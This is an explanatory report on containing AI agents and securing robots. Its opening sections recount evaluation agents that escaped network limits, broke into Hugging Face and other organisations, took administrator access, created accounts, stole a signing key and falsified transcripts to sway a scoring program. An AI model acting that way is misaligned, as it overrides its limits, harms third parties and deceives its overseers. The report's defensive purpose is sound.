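OpenAI gives its models hacking exercises in closed environments, with some safeguards switched off, to measure how well they can break into computers. During one such evaluation in July 2026, agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received unsolvable exercises, and METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the exercise's scoring program worked.

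The network boundary failed. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could use an internal service that supplied software packages and could connect to the internet. They used this service to communicate with each other and to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

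OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to the evaluation but decided they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, after the package service failed, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They removed the access, and the hacking exercises resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

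The intrusion into Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, when it did not yet know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI received a new alarm on 19 July, connected it to the breach the next day with Hugging Face's help, and disclosed its own role on 21 July.

OpenAI stopped the evaluation, removed the package service from that research environment, and ended training of the model mainly responsible. METR did not examine these measures or the events in May, so the account of the earlier warnings comes from OpenAI alone, although it is unfavorable to the company. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, focused on the period from 7 to 13 July, and relied heavily on AI programs, which they describe as often unreliable, to read the transcripts.

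### Tests with an open internet connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its models broke into three organisations during exercises run with an outside partner, Irregular. The models' instructions said that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, so the models could get online without having to escape from anything.

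In the most serious case, a model obtained login details and access to a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published a malicious software package, which was available for about an hour and ran on 15 systems.

The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had found all three cases by the following day. It notified Irregular and tried to contact the organisations on 27 July, then published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached had not noticed anything. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, points out that the first incident went undetected for roughly three months and doubts that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. Anthropic had checked most evaluations only by reviewing a sample of transcripts afterwards.

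The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that they were real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility, then concluded again that it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped. Anthropic cautions against reading a trend into three uncontrolled cases. In a later assessment, it acknowledges that its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

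Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks partners to block internet access by default and verify the block before each evaluation. The paper also mentions another incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

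An ordinary office agent is less likely to start such an attack on its own. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the software and instructions it uses for its coding product could cut attacks on out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of their previous rate. But an attacker who hijacks an agent supplies its goal, so the agent's access still has to be limited.

### A separate identity and a short-lived credential

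Each agent needs its own identity, so that other systems can tell it apart from its user and from other agents. OpenAI had given many of its test agents the same credential for the package service. When agents share a credential, the service cannot cut off one without cutting off the rest, and its records do not show which agent did what.

A company can issue individual credentials through a credential service. The program around the agent proves its identity to this service with a private key that the model never receives. It also specifies which task the agent is working on and who requested it. If the company's rules allow the task, the service signs a token, a digital pass that lists the agent, the user, the permitted actions and an expiry time. When the model requests an action, a gateway outside the agent's environment attaches the token to the request. The receiving system checks the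 signature, the permitted actions and the expiry time.

Because the gateway holds the token, the model cannot reveal it, even if a hostile email contains instructions to do so. Anthropic similarly asks its evaluation partners to keep the keys for its models outside the test environment.

A short lifetime limits how long a stolen token is useful. If a thief takes a 90-day credential at a random moment in its lifetime, it remains usable for 45 days on average, compared with seven and a half minutes for a 15-minute token. Short lifetimes don't help while an attacker controls the running agent, because the agent can request another token. The credential service should therefore stop issuing tokens for a task once the task should have finished.

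### What a purchasing agent needs

Consider a hospital agent that reorders gloves, blankets and cleaning supplies. Least privilege would give it these permissions:

- read stock levels for those supplies
- read the approved suppliers' prices
- order from those suppliers, for delivery to the hospital only
- read confirmations of its own orders
- ask a member of staff for approval

The agent does not need to add suppliers, change their bank details, pay invoices, read staff email or browse the web. A separate program can pay each invoice after the storeroom confirms that the goods have arrived and match the order. This separates ordering from payment, as accountants did long before computers.

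Suppose an attacker hijacks the agent on a Friday evening and staff notice on Monday morning. An agent with broad access uses the purchasing manager's account, which can spend $200,000 a day. With narrow access, each session receives a 15-minute token for one order of up to $2,000, and the ordering system caps the combined spending of all copies of the agent at $5,000 a day. These figures are invented, but the comparison does not depend much on the exact amounts.

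| What the attacker tries | Broad access | Narrow access, one hijacked session |
|---|---|---|
| Steal money | Add a false supplier and pay it up to $800,000 over four calendar days | No access to payments or bank details |
| Order unwanted goods | Up to the same $800,000 | One order of up to $2,000, which the hospital may be able to return |
| Read confidential data | Staff email, contracts and shared files | Stock levels, prices and the agent's own orders |
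| Keep access | Log in until someone changes the password | Token expires within 15 minutes |

An attacker who hides an instruction in a supplier's catalogue might hijack every session that reads it. The daily limit, which covers all copies of the agent together, would hold the damage to $20,000 of unwanted goods over the four days. If 30 wards each had a copy and the hospital limited only individual sessions, a single round of orders could cost $60,000.

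A person should approve larger or irreversible actions before the agent takes them. If the agent places 200 orders a day and each approval takes 30 seconds, approving every order takes 100 minutes a day, and staff will soon approve orders without reading them. If only orders above the $2,000 limit need approval and there are ten of them a day, approvals take five minutes.

The ordering system should write the approval request, showing the supplier, the amount and the delivery address, because a hijacked agent could write a reassuring summary of a bad order. The person should also approve the request on a device that the agent cannot operate. Otherwise the agent may approve its own request, as the robot arm in Sun and Zhang's tests could do by pressing a key.

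A second model can reduce the number of requests that reach a person. OpenAI's coding product has an optional model that reviews actions needing extra permissions and either blocks risky ones or asks the user. OpenAI tested it on runs from the incident, and in these preliminary experiments it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. A model that catches most dangerous actions is useful for screening requests before a person reviews them, but it is too weak to replace that person.

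Even narrow permissions can allow uses their designer did not foresee. METR found that OpenAI's agents could exchange messages using only the minimal permissions needed to install software. Permission lists therefore need to be backed by barriers that do not depend on predicting every use.

### Isolation and outgoing connections

Agents that write and run their own programs need a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from everything else. A container is a light sandbox. A virtual machine is stronger because it has its own operating system core and runs on simulated hardware, which gives a program inside it fewer ways to reach the host, but it uses more memory and usually starts more slowly than a container. After the breach, OpenAI required small virtual machines for all work in the affected research environment, and Anthropic moved its high-risk hacking exercises to stronger isolation.

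The sandbox also needs a filter that blocks outgoing connections to all but a short list of destinations. Engineers have to check what each destination can connect to in turn, following every chain of permitted connections to its end. For example, if the agent can contact a package service and that service can contact the internet, a flaw in the service can connect the agent to the internet. A company can prevent this by loading packages into the service in advance and then removing the service's outgoing access.

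OpenAI says that high-risk work is no longer allowed direct or indirect internet access, except through a service that provides stored copies of web content for specific tasks. It enforces network limits separately at the sandbox and in the surrounding group of computers. If each layer failed to stop one escape attempt in 100, and the failures were independent, one attempt in 10,000 would get through both. That independence is easily lost, for instance if the same administrator account controls both layers. OpenAI has therefore added controls to prevent programs inside these layers from changing their own network boundaries.

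Outgoing filters suit the purchasing agent, which only has to contact the ordering system. They are less effective for an email agent, which has to write to strangers, because a filter may not be able to tell an ordinary reply from one that contains stolen information. The company can still require approval before the agent sends an attachment or writes to a new address.

### Logs that an agent cannot rewrite

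A log has to remain reliable even if the agent tries to change it. Each entry can carry a hash computed from the entry itself and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, and H is the hash function. If someone alters an old entry, every later hash changes, so a separate computer that stores the latest hash can detect the alteration.

A chain of hashes does not detect an entry that was false from the start. METR found that agents had made small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, showing a different command from the one they had run. The agents wrongly expected the scoring program to read their transcripts. A company should therefore record actions outside the sandbox, at the gateway or in the system that carries them out. For the purchasing agent, the ordering system's record of what the agent sent is better evidence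 than the agent's account.

Good records helped Hugging Face investigate the attack. The company used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct the attack in hours, which would usually have taken days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attack data because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran an openly available model on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems.

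### Stopping an agent and removing its access

Stopping an agent's program does not necessarily remove the access it has gained. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material left behind by the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Agents had also taken a key that the package service used to sign credentials. They could use it to issue themselves new credentials, so cancelling individual ones would not have kept them out.

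A company therefore has to stop the agent, cancel its tokens, replace any signing key it may have reached, delete accounts it created and rebuild affected machines. It also needs a list of where each version of the model is running. OpenAI reported that it had shut down the whole family of research models by 23 July, then found and stopped another version on 29 July.

Speed matters because agents keep working while people investigate. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. Agents can do a lot before then; during the July incident, they posted more than 500 messages and files an hour on average. For its internal hacking exercises, Anthropic has added a program that blocks an apparent escape attempt before the action runs,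 ends the task and alerts a person. False alarms will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but staff had already received an alarm on 27 June and let the evaluation continue. The company also needed a rule about who must stop an agent and when, and it is now writing one.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the breach a "warning shot", and the technical report describes autonomous cooperation between agents as a major change in the threat. Yet most of the countermeasures are familiar. According to the same report, least privilege, isolation and strong authentication are still vital. A company could also have given each agent its own credential with existing technology. Monitoring a model's written reasoning is new, as is planning for agents that cooperate across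 tasks and look for flaws in their own sandbox.

### Protecting the model's weights

All these limits are outside the model, so a thief who copies its weights can run it without them, and the owner cannot revoke the copy. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets the goal of preventing theft, sabotage and manipulation of the company's models. A sabotaged or manipulated model could misbehave in every product that uses it. Signatures on the model files can expose such tampering.

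Anthropic has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights. OpenAI moved the research model's weights to restricted storage, removed the original copies and began changing the encryption keys. Limiting the speed of outgoing data transfers also helps because weights are large. Copying a one-terabyte model would take a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, but more than nine days at ten megabits per second, which gives staff time to notice.

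These measures work in a data centre, where the company controls the computers. But a robot that runs its model on board stores the weights in its buyer's home. The maker can encrypt them with a key in the security chip, but the robot must decrypt them in memory to use them, and an intruder with root access may be able to copy them from there. The maker should therefore assume that determined attackers will eventually obtain the model and study it for weaknesses.

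## Physical limits and stop functions that survive a compromise

An intruder who controls a robot's main computer can send any command to its motors. Factories have long added a second, smaller computer, called a safety controller, in case the main computer fails, though they did not add it with intruders in mind. The safety controller performs the safety functions, such as a speed limit or a protective stop, whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. It has its own sensors and can cut the power to the motors.

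The controller's program is short and rarely changes, so engineers can test it thoroughly and estimate how often it will fail. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a Siemens emergency stop with an estimated 7.35 dangerous failures per billion hours, or one in about 15,500 years of continuous use. That estimate covers worn parts and random faults, but not someone reprogramming the controller.

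### A filter between the computer and the motors

The safety controller can work as a filter. Let x be the robot's present state (its position and speed), u the command from the main computer, and f(x, u) the state that the command would produce. S is the set of safe states. The rule is:

send u if f(x, u) is in S; otherwise send u_safe

A state belongs in S only if the robot can still stop in time. A robot that is 10 centimetres from a person and moving towards them at 2 metres per second hasn't hit anyone yet, but no command can prevent the collision. The safe command must therefore keep the robot in S from any state in S. If it does, and the robot starts in S, the main computer cannot push the robot out of S.

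Take a wheeled robot with a speed limit of 1.5 metres per second. It reacts within 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. If v is its speed and d the distance to the nearest obstacle, a state is safe when

v ≤ 1.5 and 0.1v + v²/4 ≤ d

If an intruder commands the robot to drive towards a wall at 3 metres per second, the filter reduces the commanded speed to 1.5 metres per second. The robot needs 0.71 metres to stop at that speed, so the filter brakes before the distance to the wall falls below 0.71 metres. At 3 metres per second, the robot would need 2.55 metres to stop.

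A person may also be walking towards the robot. At 1.6 metres per second, the walking speed used in safety calculations, the person covers another 1.36 metres while the robot stops, so the filter has to brake when the robot and the person are still 2.07 metres apart.

The check also has to be the last step before a command reaches the motors. *Security Landscape for Robotics* (2019) describes an attack in which Alemzadeh and colleagues altered commands after a robot's software had checked them but before the robot carried them out.

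### When an intruder can change the limits

*An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, 2017) describes attacks on a factory arm made by the Swiss company ABB. The arm had a separate safety board, built mostly from relays and simple circuits, that users could not program. But the main computer stored the arm's movement settings, including speed limits and brake timings, in lightly scrambled files that an intruder could change over the network.

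The researchers halved one setting for one joint, and the arm strayed from its programmed line by less than 2 millimetres, which can be enough to ruin a workpiece. They also prepared settings meant to make the arm damage itself. They did not run these, but a technician who reviewed them confirmed that they would be destructive.

The researchers then changed the operator's handheld display to show the motors off and the arm in manual mode, when the motors were on and the arm was in automatic mode. The emergency stop button was wired to the safety board and did not depend on the display. But an operator who believes the motors are off may walk up to the arm and have no time to press the button if it moves. On ABB's YuMi, a robot designed to work beside people without a cage, software replaced the physical key for switching between the two modes. The researchers had no YuMi to test, but they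 inferred from its code that an intruder could change the mode. ABB fixed or mitigated all the flaws they reported.

IOActive's *Exploiting Industrial Collaborative Robots* describes a later test in which the security company remotely changed the safety settings of robot arms made by Universal Robots. According to SecurityWeek, the attack combined six flaws and could also disable emergency functions.

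The MiR100, a mobile robot that carries goods around factories, had the separate safety controller that this design calls for. But Taurer, Breiling and colleagues (*Case study*, 2019) disabled its protection remotely, because the controller still had its default password and accepted a new program over the robot's internal network. The robot would still detect obstacles but no longer stop for them, and an attacker could also disable the emergency stop (*Cybersecurity in Robotics*, 2021). Navigation kept working normally, so the change was hard to notice before an accident (MITRE, *CVE-2020-10276*, 2020). The maker has since fixed the flaw.

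In May 2026, Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) disclosed a more recent flaw that let anyone who could reach a certain network service on the company's robot arm controllers run commands on their operating system. The company released a fix and knew of no attacks. Its advisory does not say whether an intruder could also have changed the safety limits. Vera Mens, who found the flaw, told SecurityWeek (*Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking*) that control of even one such arm "may pose hazards to humans".

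A second computer protects people only if the first cannot reprogram it. Quarta and colleagues recommend signed settings and a hard-wired switch that the operator uses to confirm critical changes. A maker could also have the safety controller accept new limits only while someone turns a key on the robot, and wire a warning lamp directly to the motors' power supply so that no software can make it give a false signal.

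These measures are old and cheap, but they create work for owners. In a survey by Quarta and colleagues, 60% of the 20 robotics specialists who responded had needed to customise their robots' safety measures. A factory with 200 robots would have to send someone to each robot for every change.

### Why a balancing robot cannot simply switch off

When a stop cuts the power, brakes hold a factory arm still, but a walking humanoid falls, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this the "fail-passive gap". A humanoid's safe state is standing still, which requires working sensors, motors and balance software.

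A work cell built for a Unitree G1 has a light curtain across its open side and a certified safety controller outside the robot. When someone crosses the curtain, the controller sends a stop message by radio, and the robot's own software makes it stand still. Engineers can assess everything up to the radio message with existing methods, but they cannot yet certify the stopping software, which runs on the G1's ordinary computer.

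An intruder with root access to that computer could make it ignore the message. The cell has no relay that could cut the robot's power, and cutting the power would make the robot fall. A stronger design would add a second computer inside the robot that could take control of the motors from the first. It would have its own tilt sensor and a simple program for stopping the robot while keeping it upright. This would be much harder to build and certify than a relay, because the second computer would have to keep the robot balanced.

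Stopping a humanoid also takes longer. If it has one foot in the air, it usually has to finish the step first, and braking too hard can make it fall. Ding and colleagues estimate that if the radio works, the robot takes at worst about 1.1 seconds to stop after someone crosses the curtain, during which a person walks about 1.8 metres. If the radio fails, the robot may wait up to 192 milliseconds before stopping on its own, which raises the total to about 1.27 seconds, or 2 metres. Someone who jams the radio can therefore use up part of the safety distance. The team cut the connection 12 times, and the G1 stopped on its feet every time. Twelve successes make frequent falls unlikely, but they don't rule out a failure rate of about one in five.

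Speed greatly affects whether a humanoid robot can stop without falling. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) started a simulated G1 humanoid in 179,650 states taken from recorded human movements and told it to stop. It stopped upright in 96.4% of them. The success rate stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 metres per second, and the robot reached the limit of what it could recover from at around 2 to 3 metres per second.

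Their system also estimates whether an upright stop will work. If it predicts that the stop will fail, it switches the joints to damping, so that they resist movement as the robot goes down. It wrongly approved an upright stop in 3.89% of the cases where the robot would fall. If the published error rates all describe the same runs, it also rejected about a third of the upright stops that would have succeeded.

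*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to apply the filter rule to a humanoid. A state counts as safe if a fixed stopping program, started there, has at least a chosen probability of bringing the robot to a stable stance without a fall or collision. A neural network estimates this probability while the robot works and triggers the stop before the probability becomes too low. The network was trained on a known task in a known environment, so its estimates may be wrong if an intruder makes the robot move in ways that the training did not cover.

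### The ISO 25785-1 project

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is preparing ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for balancing robots. *ISO/NP 25785-1*, a notice from the British trade association MTA, explains why it is needed. The standard for driverless trucks excludes these robots, the one for industrial robots omits the risks of a robot moving around, and the one for service robots does not cover industrial sites.

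The draft covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, however many legs or wheels they have. It applies only to workplaces that bar or restrict public access. It excludes household robots, medical robots, and robots that a person steers entirely by remote control. ISO will develop a separate second part on installing the robots for particular jobs.

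Carole Franklin of the American automation association A3 told ZDNet Korea in February 2026 that the project had started in May 2025 and that publication was planned for about May 2028. More than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part. In June 2026, ISO listed the document as a committee draft on which consultation had begun, so further drafts and votes are still to come.

The published scope includes foreseeable misuse but does not mention deliberate attacks, so it leaves open whether a robot's stop function will have to work after an intruder has taken over its main computer. Research has a similar gap. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies, of which most dealt with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity.

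### Checks that finish too late

A safety controller can compare a speed with a limit in microseconds, so the check fits even within a one-millisecond balance cycle. Recognising an attack takes longer. Cao and colleagues' check for gaps in laser scans would take almost eight of these cycles. Long and colleagues' controller issues 50 commands a second, so a detector that needs two seconds of data would raise the alarm only after the robot had carried out 100 commands.

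By then the detector can only record the attack, unless a limit has kept the harm small. In 0.4 seconds, a robot's hand travels 80 centimetres at 2 metres per second but only 10 centimetres at 0.25 metres per second. A low speed limit therefore gives a slower detector time to be useful.

A maker can also run a check continuously so that the result is ready when a stop command arrives. Long and colleagues' system does this, using its most recent estimates to choose immediately between stopping upright and going down. They cite another system that predicts falls more than 400 milliseconds ahead. That is 20 of their control cycles, which gives the robot enough time to prepare for the impact but is too short for a supervisor to find and press the right button.

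### Using the stop function as a weapon

Besides giving false spoken warnings, which Steinberg and Gal tested, an attacker can abuse a stop function by interfering with its wireless signals. Quarta and colleagues warn that someone who intercepts the signals of a wireless emergency stop could halt the robot at will or block a genuine stop. Jamming the safety signal also halts the robot, because it has to stop when it loses that signal. Repeated sudden stops wear out motors and brakes.

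The safety messages in Ding and colleagues' cell carry sequence numbers and checksums, which reveal lost or garbled messages. But anyone can compute a checksum, so it does not show who sent a message. Verifying the sender requires a code computed with a secret key, an ordinary security measure that engineers can add.

A false stop is more dangerous for a humanoid. In simulations of 59 recorded movements, including runs and fight moves, Long and colleagues triggered the stop close to the moment their system rated as riskiest. The trials ended in failure in 9 of 510 cases for movements with low risk scores and in all 30 cases for those with the highest scores. The team was testing its risk estimate, but an attacker who can watch the robot and send a stop command could time the stop in the same way.

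Authentication can protect remote stop commands, but not a stop button that anyone must be able to use. The best protection against a fall is therefore to keep the robot slow and steady enough near people that it can stop safely at any moment. Requiring a person to restart the robot after each stop, as Ding and colleagues do, prevents an attacker from stopping and starting it in quick succession. However, someone then has to walk to the robot after every false stop.

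### Harm within the limits

A safety controller enforces only the limits its designers set. It will not stop a hacked robot from filming a bedroom or sending a conversation to a stranger, since neither requires movement. It also won't stop a robot from handing a patient the wrong medicine if the robot moves gently and at a permitted speed. The 2-millimetre error that Quarta and colleagues caused could weaken a weld in a car body without the arm moving too fast or pressing too hard.

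Whether a force is safe also depends on what the robot is holding. A force that is harmless from a padded hand can injure someone if the hand holds a knife, and a controller that measures only force cannot detect the knife. A false distance reading from a sensor can also make a controller approve a dangerous command.

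## Testing before release

Each kind of test finds different faults, so a maker needs several. The design of the MiR100 factory robot included password protection for its safety controller, and a design reviewer would probably have approved it. Only someone who tried to log in would have found that the default password still worked. The cheapest tests should come first, because correcting a mistake in a drawing costs far less than correcting it in 10,000 finished robots.

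### Before anyone attacks the robot

Testing starts with a threat model. Testers diagram the robot's parts and connections, list the people who will be near it, and mark the trust boundaries, where data pass from a less trusted part to a more trusted one. They then work out what an attacker could do at each boundary. The ROS 2 project's threat model for robots sorts attacks into six types: impersonating a component, altering data, denying an action afterwards, reading secrets, blocking a service and gaining extra privileges. It rates each threat from 1 to 3 on damage, ease of repetition, ease of exploitation, number of users affected and ease of discovery, then adds up the five ratings.

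The sum can put threats in the wrong order. An attack that causes massive damage but rates 1 on everything else scores 7, while an attack that rates 2 throughout scores 10. A maker should therefore rank threats to people's safety separately.

A threat model also leaves out attacks nobody thought of, such as removing points from a laser scan, which defeated two earlier defences.

In a design review, engineers who did not design the robot check its circuit diagrams, permission lists and update procedure for a countermeasure to each threat. They can spot a missing step, such as a cloud service that never checks whether a user owns the robot, but not a default password that someone forgot to change.

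Security testers need a finished robot and its firmware. They look for debug connectors, shared keys, unsigned updates and services that accept connections from anyone. The maker can save them weeks by supplying the source code and a bill of materials, which lists the product's components and where they come from. A program can then compare every component with public lists of vulnerabilities. This comparison would have flagged the unsupported release of ROS 2 on Unitree's G1.

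Code analysis also identifies suspected flaws that may not be real. In a 2026 study of three consumer robots, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues read the code for a powered exoskeleton and suspected that a conversion error could reverse a motor setting, but they did not confirm this with a working attack.

### Attacking the software and the model

A fuzzer is a program that sends a component large numbers of malformed messages and checks for crashes. The tester needs a copy of the component that restarts quickly, preferably with the motors disconnected. Fuzzing is good at finding memory errors, such as the buffer overflow in the G1 EDU's Bluetooth program.

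Fuzzing works much better if the tester knows the message format. Suppose every message must end with a correct four-byte check value. A random value is right once in about 4.3 billion tries. At 10,000 messages a second, a fuzzer that guesses the value would need about five days on average to get one message past the check. Over a Bluetooth link that carries 20 messages a second, it would need almost seven years. If the tester knows how to compute the value, every message can pass the check.

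Fuzzing misses flaws that cause no crash. Unitree's Go2 accepted a program from a stranger without crashing, because its software was working as the developers had written it. Fuzzing can also miss memory errors. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database, that Google's AI agent Big Sleep found but 150 hours of processor time on conventional fuzzing missed.

In a penetration test, testers try to break in by any route within an agreed scope. They need written permission from everyone whose systems they may touch, including the cloud provider. They often find combinations of small weaknesses that no single tool would report, but the results depend heavily on who does the testing.

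Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, asked ten professionals to spend at least ten hours each attacking a university network of about 8,000 computers. Each found at least one critical flaw, and together they found 49 different flaws. But nobody found more than 13, and most flaws appeared in only one or two people's reports. A company that hired only one of the best testers would have learned of about a quarter of these flaws.

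When two testers work separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. Suppose Anna finds 10 flaws and Ben finds 8, including 4 of Anna's 10. If Ben found the same share of all flaws, 40%, there are 20 in total. Together they found 14, so they missed 6. The real number is probably higher, because both testers tend to find the easy flaws, which inflates the overlap.

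Red teaming is authorised testing in which people or programs look for inputs that make a model or system behave harmfully. The testers need the model with the instructions, tools and filters it will have in the product, since each of these can change its behaviour. They also need a written definition of failure, because without one they might record it as helpful when an agent follows instructions in an email to lower a joint limit. Red teaming cannot rule out a backdoor whose trigger nobody tries, and a harmful text output doesn't show how far the robot's arm would move before something stopped it.

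### Trials on the whole robot

Some failures appear only when all the parts run together. Surve and colleagues describe how an attacker could overwrite a robot's firmware through a debug port. This could make the robot miscalculate its position and give the wrong position to the program that chooses its actions, without the attacker having to break into anything else. They also cite an experiment in which one malicious participant overloaded a cloud service shared by several robots. The network lost 35% of its data packets, and robots slowed to 4 or 5 centimetres per second, failed their tasks and crashed.

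Trials on hardware also show whether a defence is fast enough. Surve and colleagues report that an intrusion prevention program on TIAGo, a wheeled service robot, took 0.8 to 1.2 seconds to react to unauthorised commands. A moving arm could hit someone in that time.

Testers need a robot they can risk damaging, a fenced area, a dummy in place of a person, and an emergency stop that doesn't depend on the software under attack. A humanoid also needs a harness to catch it if it falls. Physical trials are slow, so testers can cover only a small fraction of the situations a robot will meet.

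The trials should include people, because an attacker can use a robot to manipulate them, and testing the robot's software alone would not reveal that risk. In one experiment that Surve and colleagues cite, a Pepper robot followed people into secure areas and persuaded every participant to plug in an unknown USB device.

After the maker has repaired the flaws, the testers attack again. They need the repaired version and their notes from the original attack. They first repeat the attack exactly to see whether the maker has blocked it, then vary it to see whether the maker has removed the cause. Testers should also examine the rest of the repaired component, because it may contain other flaws. Researchers found one serious flaw in the G1's Bluetooth Wi-Fi set-up in 2025 and a different one in 2026. This retest will miss any new flaw that the repair has caused elsewhere in the robot.

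### Scoring a robot across seven layers

Buyers and managers often want a single number that summarises a robot's security. Surve and colleagues developed one for humanoids. They collected 39 attacks and 35 defences from the studies in their review and sorted them into seven layers: the physical body, sensing, data processing, middleware, decision-making, applications and the social interface. (Data processing includes the fast control loops, applications include remote control and updates, and the social interface covers speech and gestures.)

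Their method, RISK-MAP, first gives each attack i a weight:

wᵢ = λᵢ × ιᵢ

Here λ is the attack's likelihood, from 0 to 1, and ι is its impact, from 0 (negligible) to 1 (catastrophic). An attack that cannot apply to the robot, for instance because the robot lacks the sensor it targets, has a weight of zero.

The next step is to rate each defence j against each attack:

εᵢⱼ = γᵢⱼ × μⱼ

The value γ is how well the defence can work against that attack, and μ is how fully the robot implements it. Both run from 0 to 1 in steps of a quarter. The method then combines all the defences against an attack, on the assumption that they work independently:

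κᵢ = 1 − (1 − εᵢ₁) × (1 − εᵢ₂) × … × (1 − εᵢ₃₅)

The final score is the weighted average of this coverage over all the attacks:

score = 100% × (sum of wᵢκᵢ) / (sum of wᵢ)

Consider an invented delivery robot that faces only three attacks.

| Attack | Weight (λ × ι) | Defences (γ × μ) | Coverage κ | Weight × coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged movement commands | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | Message authentication 0.75 × 1; intrusion detection 0.5 × 0.5 | 1 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.81 | 0.325 |
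| Eavesdropping on the camera | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | Encryption 1 × 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.180 |
| False software update | 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 | Signed updates 1 × 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0.74 | | | 0.505 |

The score is 0.505 / 0.74, or 68%, although the robot would install any software that an attacker sent it. If the maker removed the update function, the false update would no longer apply and the score would rise to 79%, but the maker could no longer repair the robot's other flaws remotely.

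Surve and colleagues applied the full method to three humanoids. Digit, a warehouse robot made by Agility Robotics, scored 79.5%, the G1 EDU scored 48.9%, and Pepper scored 39.9%.

### What the percentage hides

The researchers based the scores on public datasheets, official documentation and a standard deployment scenario, without attacking the robots. They have not published the individual ratings, so nobody else can recompute the results. Documents usually describe how a robot is meant to work. A datasheet may state that a robot encrypts its Bluetooth traffic, but it won't mention a shared key like the G1's. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, who examined a real G1, report that its Bluetooth flaw persisted across firmware versions.

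Surve and colleagues used a Monte Carlo simulation to check how much their scores depended on uncertain ratings. They recalculated the scores 1,000 times, each time changing the ratings at random by up to 25%. The results varied by 3.2 percentage points for Digit, 4.1 for the G1 EDU and 2.8 for Pepper.

This shows that small, unrelated errors hardly affect the scores, because ratings that are too high offset others that are too low. The simulation does not cover errors that all go in the same direction. If the documents for the example delivery robot had described twice as much protection as the robot had, its correct score would be 37%, not 68%. The simulation also does not cover missing defences, because it never lowers a rating of 1 below 0.75, even though the defence may not exist on the robot.

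The formula can also overrate combinations of weak defences. If a defence has a 25% effect and a robot only half implements it, its coverage is 12.5%. The formula gives ten such defences a combined coverage of 74%, but this assumes that they fail independently, and defences that share an administrator account do not.

The seven layer scores are also easy to misread, because each measures how much a layer's defences help against all 39 attacks, not how hard the layer itself is to attack. This is why the paper can list the application layer as a strength of the G1 EDU while listing unauthorised access to the robot's programming interfaces, an attack on that layer, as a weakness.

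A robot with a good overall score can still have a dangerous chain of weaknesses. Surve and colleagues also estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much risk remains when an attack spreads through several layers. For Digit, the estimate was about 0.113 for a path from data processing through decision-making to applications. For Pepper, whose overall score was half of Digit's, it was about 0.078 for a path from sensing through data processing to decision-making.

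The researchers warn against using the totals to rank robots with different abilities, since a simpler robot may score higher just because it has fewer parts to attack. They recommend the method mainly for diagnosing a single robot. The method would be more convincing for diagnosis if every implementation rating above zero referred to a test in which someone had tried to defeat the defence.

### What a run of failed attacks proves

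If testers show a robot misleading signs 300 times and it never obeys one, the true success rate of such attacks could be zero, or it could be too low to show up reliably in 300 attempts.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level:

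(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

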